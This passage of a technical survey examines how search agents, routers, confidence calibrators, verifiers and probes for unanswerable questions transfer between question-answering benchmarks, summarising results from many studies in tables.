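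Search-R1 was trained on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so it can serve as a target-trained reference. Against it, the relative transfer loss is 5% on HotpotQA and slightly negative on Natural Questions, far below the losses of about 30% for BERT readers. Much of what an agent learns from benchmark questions seems to be how to use the search engine and give short answers, which it can also learn from other questions. The largest loss against Search-R1 was on MuSiQue, where Yue and colleagues' agent scored 10.4 and Search-R1 scored 16.8. Published scores for Search-R1 differ between papers, so each comparison here uses scores from a single paper.

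### Harder questions

Losses are larger when the target questions are harder than the source questions. *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, then tested it on Bamboogle, FRAMES (whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and MoreHopQA (which adds arithmetic and other reasoning to multi-hop questions).

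| Agent | Source benchmarks, F1 | Target benchmarks, F1 | Source benchmarks, cover match | Target benchmarks, cover match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, untrained | 37.8 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 30.3 |
| Gain | 16.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 6.1 |

Less than a fifth of the gain transferred when measured by F1, and a little under half when measured by cover match, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference. The difference suggests that some of the F1 gain on the source benchmarks came from learning how their answers are worded.

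He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, tested a 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 on FRAMES, FanOutQA and SimpleQA. FanOutQA questions require looking up many entities, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that language models often get wrong. Their own agent, WebSeer, trained on longer searches and could submit an answer, see its score and try again. A language model judged the answers.

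| System, 14 billion parameters | Search engine | FanOutQA | FRAMES | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | local copy of Wikipedia | 12.6 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | live web | 45.5 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| WebSeer | live web | 55.4 | 56.1 | 90.0 |

Search-R1 did much worse than a model with no search training, but it also had a weaker search engine, so the table mixes two causes. Another result from He and colleagues helps separate them on SimpleQA, where the prompted Qwen2.5 model scored 65.4 in a test that seems to have used the local Wikipedia. The model's HotpotQA score in that test matches its score with the local Wikipedia. If so, about 20 points of the 49-point difference come from the search engine. The other 29 come from Search-R1 itself and from the prompted model's extra tools for opening web pages and running code.

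Results on the ordinary benchmarks are similarly mixed when both systems search the local Wikipedia. Search-R1 scored higher than the prompted model on MuSiQue (36.9 to 29.7) and PopQA (56.3 to 46.1), but lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA (57.0 to 70.9) and Bamboogle (64.8 to 72.0). Training on a source benchmark can therefore leave an agent worse on some targets than a prompted model of the same size.

### From a sandbox to live search

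Live search costs money and its results change from day to day, so some developers train agents in a sandbox, a fixed copy of the web with its own search engine. Coelho and colleagues trained agents on 25,000 machine-written questions about pages in ClueWeb22, a 2022 crawl of the web. The agents first learned to imitate successful searches by a larger model and were then trained with reinforcement learning. The developers tested them with a live web search service on the seven benchmarks, which had supplied none of the training questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, for agents with 1.7 billion parameters.

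| Stage of training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, untrained | 37.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 16.3 | 54.5 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| After imitation | 54.8 | 47.2 | 54.4 | 24.6 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 86.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.7 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 38.0 | 70.1 | 54.2 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning added only about 2 points on the three single-hop benchmarks, where imitation provided most of the gain, but 13 to 25 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks. The gains hold when both the questions and the search engine change, and the agent does about as well as 7-billion-parameter agents trained on benchmark questions. The scores don't show how much the change of search engine lowered performance, because the questions changed at the same time.

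Results were more mixed on tasks less like question answering over Wikipedia. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent scored 21.4 on GAIA, which contains tasks for general assistants, and 8.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions. Both scores are close to those of earlier agents with up to 7 billion parameters. On WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites, it scored 35.4, against 37.2 for an earlier agent of the same size. Coelho and colleagues attribute the lower score to the benchmark's use of several languages, since their training questions were all in English.

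### Missing documents and search limits

The shared Wikipedia corpus can itself affect results because it lacks some of the documents that questions depend on. Zhao and colleagues checked it against the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and found 295,331 of them missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they sampled from these benchmarks, 3,321 needed evidence that no search of the corpus could find.

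The agent still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, so GRPO's advantages were all 0. On the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, the agent earned reward for answers that its searches could not have supported.

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the corpus, then trained and tested agents with both versions. The table gives exact match scores for 8-billion-parameter agents trained with Search-R1's reward. Only Bamboogle and PopQA test zero-shot transfer, because the training questions came from the other three benchmarks.

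| Corpus in training | Corpus in testing | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Completed | 70.6 | 57.9 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| Completed | Original | 46.0 | 50.8 | 21.5 | 49.0 | 40.3 |
| Original | Completed | 60.8 | 51.1 | 20.1 | 45.2 | 42.6 |
| Original | Original | 43.8 | 44.6 | 15.8 | 46.6 | 39.1 |

Adding documents only at test time raised the 2WikiMultiHopQA score of the agent trained on the original corpus by 17 points. Some of the low "out-of-domain" scores on that benchmark and on MuSiQue in the usual test are therefore due to missing evidence, which training cannot fix. With the original corpus, an agent trained on MuSiQue questions scored only 15.8 on MuSiQue. Search-R1 scored 16.1 in Wang and colleagues' test without training on MuSiQue, though it uses a different base model.

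Agents trained on the original corpus also did worse when tested on the completed one, scoring 14% lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 26% lower on MuSiQue than agents trained on the completed corpus. The loss was under 2 points on Bamboogle and PopQA. The difference nearly vanished when Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 questions from training, which suggests that the unsupported rewards caused it.

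Reward design also affects the source and target benchmarks differently. In this setup, Search-R1's reward gave the best scores of four designs on the three source benchmarks. But a method that also gives credit for individual searches beat it on Bamboogle (52.0 to 47.0), and another such method beat it on PopQA (44.6 to 42.8). Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the 5-point lead there is about six questions.

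The search limit can also change between training and use. An agent trained with Search-R1's reward and a limit of eight searches scored 39.6 on PopQA, but only 15.0 when the limit was lowered to four. It had learned to make about four searches for almost any question, even PopQA's single-fact ones, and the lower limit probably cut it off before it could answer. An agent trained with one of the alternative rewards averaged 1.4 searches, and its score did not fall under the lower limit.

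An agent trained with a limit of four searches still averaged 1.7 when allowed 32, and its scores barely changed. An agent that has learned to stop after two searches is therefore unlikely to search longer just because a target benchmark such as FanOutQA requires it.

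## Transfer of routers

A router picks one of several options for each question. The options can be language models of different sizes, agents (language models with different prompts), retrievers, or texts to search with. A router contributes only its choices, so a transferred router needs to be compared on the target benchmark with a router trained there and with the best fixed choice. The best fixed choice is the single option that scores highest when used for every question.

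### How a router learns from logged outcomes

To make training data, a developer runs every option on every training question and logs the score and the cost. If option m earns a reward r(x, m) between 0 and 1 on question x and costs c(x, m) dollars, its utility is

u(x, m) = r(x, m) − λ × c(x, m)

where λ sets how much cost matters. For a new question, the router estimates each option's reward and cost from the log and picks the option with the highest estimated utility. The simplest router, kNN (k-nearest neighbours), turns the question into a vector and averages the logged results of the k training questions with the closest vectors.

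A router can also learn a weight for each option. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveRouter*, route among 24 agents, which combine four language models with six ways of prompting. For each training question q, the target weight of agent a is

p*(a | q) = exp(F1_a(q) / τ) / Σ_b exp(F1_b(q) / τ)

with τ = 0.25. If three agents have F1 scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, their target weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training brings the router's own weights close to these. At test time, the system asks the agents in order of weight, stops once enough of the weight agrees on one answer, and takes a weighted vote.

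The log covers only the options used to produce it. Adaptive-RAG, for example, uses a classifier to choose no search, one search or several for each question. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out that these classes may not match what another language model can do. A large model may answer from memory a question that a small model has to search for, so replacing the model can change the correct route for the same question.

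### Learning the dataset instead of the question

The easiest pattern to learn from such a log is which option does best on average. If the training questions come from several benchmarks, the next easiest is which option does best on each benchmark, because a question's topic and format usually reveal its source. Predicting which option will succeed on one particular question is much harder.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of routing questions to language models on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by 0.22 points on average, and kNN was among the best on every benchmark. All of them were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. On hard questions, which only a few of the models answer correctly, the routers chose the models that were strongest overall about as often as on other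 questions. Ten times more training data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average.

Results on LLMRouterBench, a test with 21 datasets and 33 models, are consistent with this explanation. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores of 68.01 for the best single model, 71.94 for the best router and 91.64 for the oracle. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight gives 73.10, so the best router could have scored higher by using only the dataset each question came from.

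Recognizing which dataset a question comes from stops helping a router when the dataset is new. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* on two collections of benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, which include mathematics and exam questions. They encoded the questions with GTE, a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Over 95% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own dataset. When they removed that dataset from training, about 80% of the neighbours came from a single other dataset, which was rarely the best one for choosing a model. The kNN router then did no better than always using the best single model, with a mean utility of 0.6615 against 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7529 against 0.7575 on SPROUT.

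### A router trained on HotpotQA

Huang and colleagues trained their router on 500 HotpotQA questions and ran it on three other benchmarks, including NGQA, which asks whether a food suits a person's health profile. The table lists F1 scores. The majority vote counts all 24 agents equally and needs no training.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | NewsQA | NGQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router and prompts trained on the target | 77.7 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
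| HotpotQA router, original prompts | 56.3 | 55.1 | 38.4 |
| Relative transfer loss | 27.6% | 15.0% | 28.9% |
| HotpotQA router, HotpotQA prompts | 57.4 | 59.9 | 45.1 |
| Relative transfer loss | 26.1% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| One agent chosen at random | 54.8 | 58.1 | 47.4 |
| Majority vote of all agents | 67.7 | 59.3 | 48.4 |

With the original prompts, the transferred router did worse than the majority vote on all three targets, and worse than a random agent on two. Most of the loss comes from the routing. Routers trained on each target with the same prompts scored 76.7, 63.8 and 50.3, and the transferred router still scored 27%, 14% and 24% lower than these.

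The router transferred to NGQA probably learned which model scores highest on HotpotQA. That model was gpt-oss-20b, which scored 67 to 69 with every prompting method, while the other three models scored below 60. On NGQA, gpt-oss-20b was the weakest model, at 34 to 36, and the transferred router scored 38.4, not far above that.

The same explanation fails on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where gpt-oss-20b was again the strongest model and scored at least 71.7 with every prompt. Always using it would have beaten the transferred router by 15 points. The router must have selected that model less often on the new questions, but Huang and colleagues do not investigate why.

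### Transfer of optimized prompts

The second HotpotQA row in the table uses prompts that the system revised during training. After each round, another language model rewrites the prompts of agents that do badly but still get a high weight from the router. The system keeps a rewrite only if it doesn't clearly hurt performance on validation questions. Typical rewrites tell an agent to give its best guess instead of declining, or to trace every entity in the question through the text before answering.

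This advice is not specific to HotpotQA, which may be why it helped on other benchmarks. Transferring the prompts raised F1 by 4.8 points on NewsQA and 6.7 on NGQA, but by only 1.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Exact match on NGQA stayed at 4.3, compared with 9.7 for the router trained on NGQA. Each test set has 100 questions, so these scores amount to about four and ten correct answers.

The router was transferred along with the prompts, so these results don't isolate how well the prompts transfer. A router trained on NGQA gained 3.3 points from prompts optimized on NGQA, about half as much as the transferred router gained from the HotpotQA prompts. The transferred router may have gained more because it relied on weaker agents, which had more room to improve. Running the HotpotQA prompts with a router trained on NGQA would separate the two effects.

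### Predicting whether a small model will be right

Some routers choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. RouteLLM, for example, learns from past comparisons when the cheap model is good enough. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) trains a simplified version, a logistic regression on the question's vector that predicts whether a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters will answer correctly. The training data is 1,000 labelled questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

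Nguyen compared it with two signals that need no training. One is self-assessment, the probability that the small model outputs "yes" when asked whether it can answer the question. The other is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. For a two-token answer, this average is −0.16 if the token probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and −1.41 if they are 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three small models.

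| Signal | Training | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM-style classifier | 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Self-assessment | none | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Log-probability of the answer | none | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The classifier scored close to chance on TriviaQA. A version trained on one model's results did transfer to the other two, scoring 0.663 to 0.675. The classifier had apparently learned which MMLU-Pro questions are hard for small models in general, which helped little on trivia.

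The untrained signals rose because the small models' errors were easier to predict on TriviaQA, not because of transfer. The transfer gap is unknown, since Nguyen did not train a classifier on TriviaQA. Log-probability is also slower to obtain than the classifier's prediction, because the small model has to answer first. That took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, whereas the classifier takes less than a millisecond.

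### Choosing what to search with

Bacellar (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, built a router for the second search of a two-hop question. A sentence from the article found first can help, as the one naming Andrew Wood does for the Mother Love Bone question. A question such as "Which of these two people was born earlier?" already names both people, so a sentence from the first article adds little. RegimeRouter chooses between ranking passages by the question q alone and ranking them by the question and the sentence s together:

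score(d) = 0.75 × f(q) · h(d) + 0.25 × f(s) · h(d)

where f and h are the question and passage encoders. The router is a logistic regression on five features. Three describe the question: whether it has a comparison word, whether it starts like a yes/no question, and how many proper nouns it contains. The other two are the number of new proper nouns in the sentence and the sentence's share of the passage. Bacellar trained it on 881 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with labels showing whether adding the sentence had improved retrieval.

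| Benchmark | Role | Recall@5, question only | Recall@5, RegimeRouter | Gain | Questions gained / lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | source | 0.842 | 0.898 | 5.6 | 54 / 5 | <0.001 |
| MuSiQue | target | 0.644 | 0.696 | 5.3 | 22 / 6 | 0.002 |
| HotpotQA | target | 0.856 | 0.867 | 1.1 | 14 / 8 | 0.143 |

The gain on MuSiQue is nearly as large as on the source benchmark, but the router's choices may have contributed little to it. By Bacellar's analysis, every MuSiQue question in the test is of the kind that needs the sentence, so always adding it might have done as well as routing or better. Bacellar reports the always-add baseline only for 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the question and the sentence weighted equally. Always adding the sentence gained 5.1 points there, and routing gained another 1.5.

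The scores also cover only questions whose first search succeeded. When that search fails, the sentence comes from a wrong passage, so the gain over all questions is probably smaller.

The router's confidence transferred less well than its choices. One variant gave the sentence more weight when the router assigned a higher probability that it would help. This raised the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 6.6 points, but cut it to 2.6 on MuSiQue and turned it into a loss of 0.2 on HotpotQA. The router gave MuSiQue questions lower probabilities, although all of them needed the sentence.

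### Choosing a retriever by what it found

*RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) routes among five retrievers: BM25, a dense retriever, SPLADE-v3, ColBERTv2 and HippoRAG2, which links passages in a graph. It runs all five, and a small reranker scores each retriever's five passages against the question. A second small network then compares the five results and picks one set for the reader. The training target has the same form as Huang and colleagues' and uses the F1 of the reader's answer from each set.

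Six and colleagues trained their router on Natural Questions, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then retrained it with one dataset left out at a time and tested it on that dataset. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Left-out dataset | Best fixed retriever | Trained on all four | Trained without it | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.293 | 0.417 | 0.421 | 103% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.239 | 0.361 | 0.342 | 84% |
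| MuSiQue | 0.270 | 0.318 | 0.294 | 49% |
| Natural Questions | 0.345 | 0.350 | 0.348 | too small to measure |

The share of gain kept is more informative here than the relative transfer loss. On MuSiQue, the relative loss is only 8%, although the router lost half its advantage. A fixed retriever already achieves most of the score, and that part is included in the relative loss as successful transfer.

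The router also handled a retriever it had not been trained on. Leaving one retriever out of training lowered F1 by 0.2 to 1.2 points, averaged over the datasets, and the router still chose the new retriever for 20% to 40% of the questions where it was the best choice. When Six and colleagues kept the router and replaced the reader with another language model, 71% of the gain remained.

These shifts are moderate because all four datasets are built from Wikipedia and three of them are multi-hop. The scores cover only the 18.7% of test questions on which the two best retrievers differed by at least 0.05 F1. Over all questions, the gain over the best fixed retriever falls from 7.7 points to 2.3.

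### Headroom

A router can gain at most its headroom, the oracle's score minus the best fixed choice's score. Six and colleagues found the least headroom of their four datasets on Natural Questions, where the router gained only 0.4 points even when trained on that dataset. The router's result when it was not trained on Natural Questions is therefore almost no evidence about transfer.

A high baseline can still leave a lot of room for improvement. Searching with the question alone gets about the same recall on HotpotQA (0.856) as on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.842), but Bacellar estimates that a perfect choice would add 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 11.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The router's 1.1-point gain on HotpotQA is therefore a large part of the possible improvement.

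An oracle can also overstate the headroom, because it counts a model's lucky guess as a success. Lu and colleagues checked this by sampling ten answers per question and taking the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap in their data. The headroom can still be small for a different set of models. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), a study of commercial routers, found that adding models to a well-chosen pair gains at most one point, even with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty.

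### Does it matter what the router reads?

A common explanation for these results is that features of the question transfer badly, while features of the retrieved or generated text transfer well. Several of the comparisons fit this explanation.

| Router or signal | Input | Result on an unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM-style classifier | question | near chance |
| kNN with GTE vectors | question | same as the best single model |
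| Log-probability | generated answer | well above chance |
| RAGCompass | passages from each retriever | keeps 49% to 103% of its gain |
| RegimeRouter | question and a retrieved sentence | gains 5.3 and 1.1 points |
| EvolveRouter | question and its context | loses 15% to 29% of F1 |

EvolveRouter is the clearest exception. Its input includes the entities in the question's context and the links between them, and it still transferred badly.

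The other comparisons change more than the input. Nguyen's classifier could overfit to MMLU-Pro because, unlike log-probability, it was trained. Six and colleagues also tested three routers that choose a retriever without reading its passages, and none beat the best fixed retriever on a dataset left out of training. But they didn't beat it when trained on all four datasets either, so there was no gain that could fail to transfer. The routers were also simplified versions of published systems.

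Signals based on the question alone can also transfer. Nguyen's self-assessment reached 0.703 on TriviaQA, although the prompt included retrieved text for only 2.6% of the questions. Torti and colleagues kept the question as the only input but replaced the GTE vector with a language model's internal state after it read the question. On datasets left out of training, this raised the kNN router's mean utility from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on SPROUT. Both new scores were higher than the best single model's.

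Much of that improvement came from recognizing the answer format. With GTE vectors, 76% of a RouterBench question's neighbours shared its format (multiple choice or free text), compared with 99.9% with the internal state. Restricting the GTE neighbours to the same format recovered most of the gain on RouterBench but little of it on SPROUT. The gains also depended on weighing cost, since no router beat the best single model on an unseen dataset when λ was 0 and only accuracy counted.

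The size of the shift also matters. In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained on MMLU-Pro's science and engineering questions were tested on its humanities and social science questions. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than routers trained on a full mixture of data, and a kNN router lost only 0.4.

A better explanation is that a router transfers when its features predict the best choice in the same way on both benchmarks. Whether a set of passages contains the answer affects the best choice in much the same way everywhere. But the best model for a topic, or the agent that usually wins, can change with the benchmark. That change is a concept shift, even when the router has read the retrieved text.

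Six and colleagues tested part of this by giving their router a learned label for each retriever alongside the passages, which lets it remember which retriever usually performs best. When ColBERTv2 was left out of training, the router with labels chose it for nearly every test question and scored an F1 of 0.271, below the 0.278 of the best fixed retriever. Without the labels, the router scored 0.348. They ran this comparison only for unseen retrievers, so it does not show how much the labels would lower F1 on an unseen dataset.

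## Transfer of verifiers and detectors of unanswerable questions

Some components assess what the rest of the system has found or written, and the system uses their output to decide whether to answer, keep searching or abstain. A verifier checks evidence against a claim. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations (the vectors the model computes as it processes text) to predict, for example, whether the model's answer will be wrong. With a confidence threshold, the system answers if a score is above the cut-off and abstains otherwise.

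Verifiers and detectors of unanswerable questions can fail on a new benchmark in two ways. They may rank cases badly, which lowers AUROC. They may also rank cases well but score them higher or lower than on the source benchmark, so that a cut-off chosen there no longer works.

### A reader's own confidence

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies reader models that may abstain. The reader returns an answer with a confidence c, and the system shows the answer only if c is at least a threshold γ. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the 60 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 20%. Lowering γ raises coverage and usually risk.

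The simplest confidence score is MaxProb, the probability the reader gives its best answer, which is similar to the log-probability that Nguyen used for routing. Kamath and colleagues trained a BERT reader on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The reader's exact match was 81.0 on SQuAD and between 18.0 and 48.4 on the others. When MaxProb was 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the others. A single threshold therefore accepts too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

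As a remedy, they trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that uses the passage length, the answer length and the reader's five highest probabilities to predict whether the reader's answer is right. They trained it on data from SQuAD and a second dataset, which was never the test dataset. The table shows coverage averaged over all 20 pairs of second dataset and test dataset.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
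|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with the reader also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the SQuAD reader's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A few examples from a second dataset were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the reader. The gain was larger when the second dataset resembled the test dataset. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most, as they did when Talmor and Berant transferred readers between datasets. No dataset helped much on HotpotQA.

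The calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset. MaxProb therefore ranks answers about as well as the calibrator within one dataset, and its main weakness is that its values are not comparable between datasets. Passage length varies a lot between datasets, which probably helps the calibrator correct for this. Without passage length as a feature, the calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

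Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the scoring. Kamath and colleagues sampled 100 confident wrong answers from a test on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different spans.

### Moving a threshold

Language models in 2026 have the same problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained an answer selector for Qwen3-14B, a model that answers from memory here. The selector is a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter, trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions to predict which are correct. For a threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns 0. The average score, called utility, is then

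U = coverage × (accuracy of the given answers − τ)

If τ is 0.85 and the system answers 30% of questions with 80% accuracy, U is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.85) = −0.015, slightly worse than never answering.

On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with the model's own calibrated confidence, and cut the error rate among given answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Terven and colleagues also ran it, without refitting, on an open version of Natural Questions. It still beat the model's own confidence, but its utility, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, was below zero, so at one or both thresholds its answers were less accurate than the threshold requires.

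Conformal risk control sets the threshold for answering on a calibration set so that the error rate on future questions stays below a budget with high probability. The guarantee holds only if the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution, and a new benchmark breaks that condition. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), the method exceeded the error budget for some group of questions in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of question types. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed the violations for two models on a science exam benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. With separate thresholds on the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B answered no questions.

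Thresholds sometimes transfer between similar datasets. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, kept error rates roughly at their targets on FactScore, another benchmark of long factual answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe and its threshold from one mathematics benchmark worked nearly as well on a second as a probe trained on that second benchmark.

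### A verifier for search agents

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, use a verifier to decide when a search agent should stop. HALT works in three steps.

1. Before the search, the system lists the claims that the evidence has to support, one per hop. For the Mother Love Bone question, one claim would concern the member who died and another that member's earlier band.
2. After each search, the verifier compares every new sentence with every claim and outputs MATCH, PARTIAL or NULL. The system keeps the strongest label so far for each claim.
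3. The agent stops once every claim has a MATCH, or after eight searches.

The verifier is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 9,626 pairs of claims and sentences from HotpotQA. Roh and Han used HotpotQA's annotations to label each pair as MATCH if the annotators marked the sentence as supporting the claim, PARTIAL if it is another sentence from the same page, and NULL if it is from an irrelevant passage. They built a test set from 2WikiMultiHopQA in the same way.

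They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Each score combines precision and recall over labelled pairs, not over the words of an answer.

| Trained on | Training steps | Tested on | Score on source | Score on target | Target-trained reference | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.911 | −0.029 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 100 | HotpotQA | 0.911 | 0.859 | 0.930 | 0.071 |

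The verifier trained on HotpotQA lost nothing on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Memory of particular pages can't explain this, because only 2.3% of the supporting pages in the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample also appear in the verifier's training data. The score dropped by 5.2 points when a verifier trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA was tested on HotpotQA.

The reverse verifier had only a tenth of the training steps, which probably explains part of the asymmetry. On 2WikiMultiHopQA's test pairs, it scored 2.9 points below a verifier that had never trained on that dataset. This suggests it was undertrained and makes 0.911 a poor reference. HotpotQA's pairs also seem slightly harder, since even the HotpotQA verifier scored a point lower on them than on 2WikiMultiHopQA's.

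These two effects may not account for the whole drop. Short training lowers a verifier's scores on both its source and its target, so it causes a drop from source to target only if it lowers the target score more. Training on 2WikiMultiHopQA's template-based questions may also leave a verifier able to recognize fewer kinds of support for a claim. Training the reverse verifier for 1,000 steps would help separate these explanations.

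*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a similar but much larger asymmetry in probes related to a model's checks of its own answers. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.986 for a probe trained on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for one trained on MNLI.

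### When the claims are generated

Annotated claims exist only for benchmarks, so a deployed system has to write its own. Roh and Han had a 3-billion-parameter model generate claims from the question alone, then compared these with the annotated claims on an agent of the same size. Without HALT, the agent made about 5.5 searches per question.

| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
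| Searches saved, annotated claims | 37% | 45% | 20% |
| Searches saved, generated claims | 17% | 18% | 2% |
| Change in exact match, annotated claims | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Change in exact match, generated claims | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With generated claims, HALT kept less than half of the savings on the two-hop datasets and about a tenth on MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four claims. Accuracy barely changed, because poor claims mostly made the agent search longer. The generated claims often named the wrong entities, and their overlap with the annotated ones was 0.701 F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.455 on HotpotQA. When none of the entities matched, the agent never stopped early.

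The verifier was less strict on HotpotQA than on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When Roh and Han gave it claims from a different question, the share of questions on which HALT stopped the agent fell from 59% to 3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 68% to 20% on HotpotQA.

The results also depend on the search corpus. In the main experiments, the agent searched a small pool of passages that contained the evidence. When Roh and Han let it search all of Wikipedia, its exact match on HotpotQA fell from 30.6 to 10.9, and HALT stopped it on 6.4% of questions instead of 67.6%, even with annotated claims. The agent's exact match on the questions where HALT stopped it was 39.1, but searching to the end would still have given 35.9, so most of the advantage over the overall score comes from which questions they were.

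### Probes for unanswerable questions

A verifier needs a claim to check, whereas a probe needs only the question and any passage that comes with it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses the vector h from one layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and fits a logistic regression:

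p(unanswerable) = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The experiments cover six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets, two for each of three reasons why a question may be unanswerable.

- SUM and UMWP contain mathematics problems, and the unanswerable ones omit a quantity or other necessary information.
- SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair questions with text, and the unanswerable ones come with text that lacks the answer.
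- SelfAware and KUQ contain questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

| Training and test data | Same reason? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, average per model | yes | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, both directions | yes | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both directions | yes | 0.77 to 0.90 |
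| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, both directions | no | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, both directions | no | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | no | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Probes transferred consistently between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. When the reasons differed, the result depended on the model and the pair of datasets. One probe had an AUROC of 0.17, which means that if we pair each unanswerable question with each answerable one, the probe gave the unanswerable question the lower score in 83% of pairs. Reversing its output would make it a good detector, but a developer without labels from the target dataset wouldn't know to do that.

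The near-chance transfer from SelfAware may be partly due to how the dataset was built. Its answerable questions come from ordinary question answering datasets, while the unanswerable ones were written separately, so the two groups differ in style. A classifier that uses only the words of the question reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware. A probe could therefore score well there by recognizing style, which does not help on mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from the question's words, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models and stayed below 0.65 in the other three. They leave open whether models represent the different kinds of unanswerability separately.

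### How the choice of layer changes the verdict

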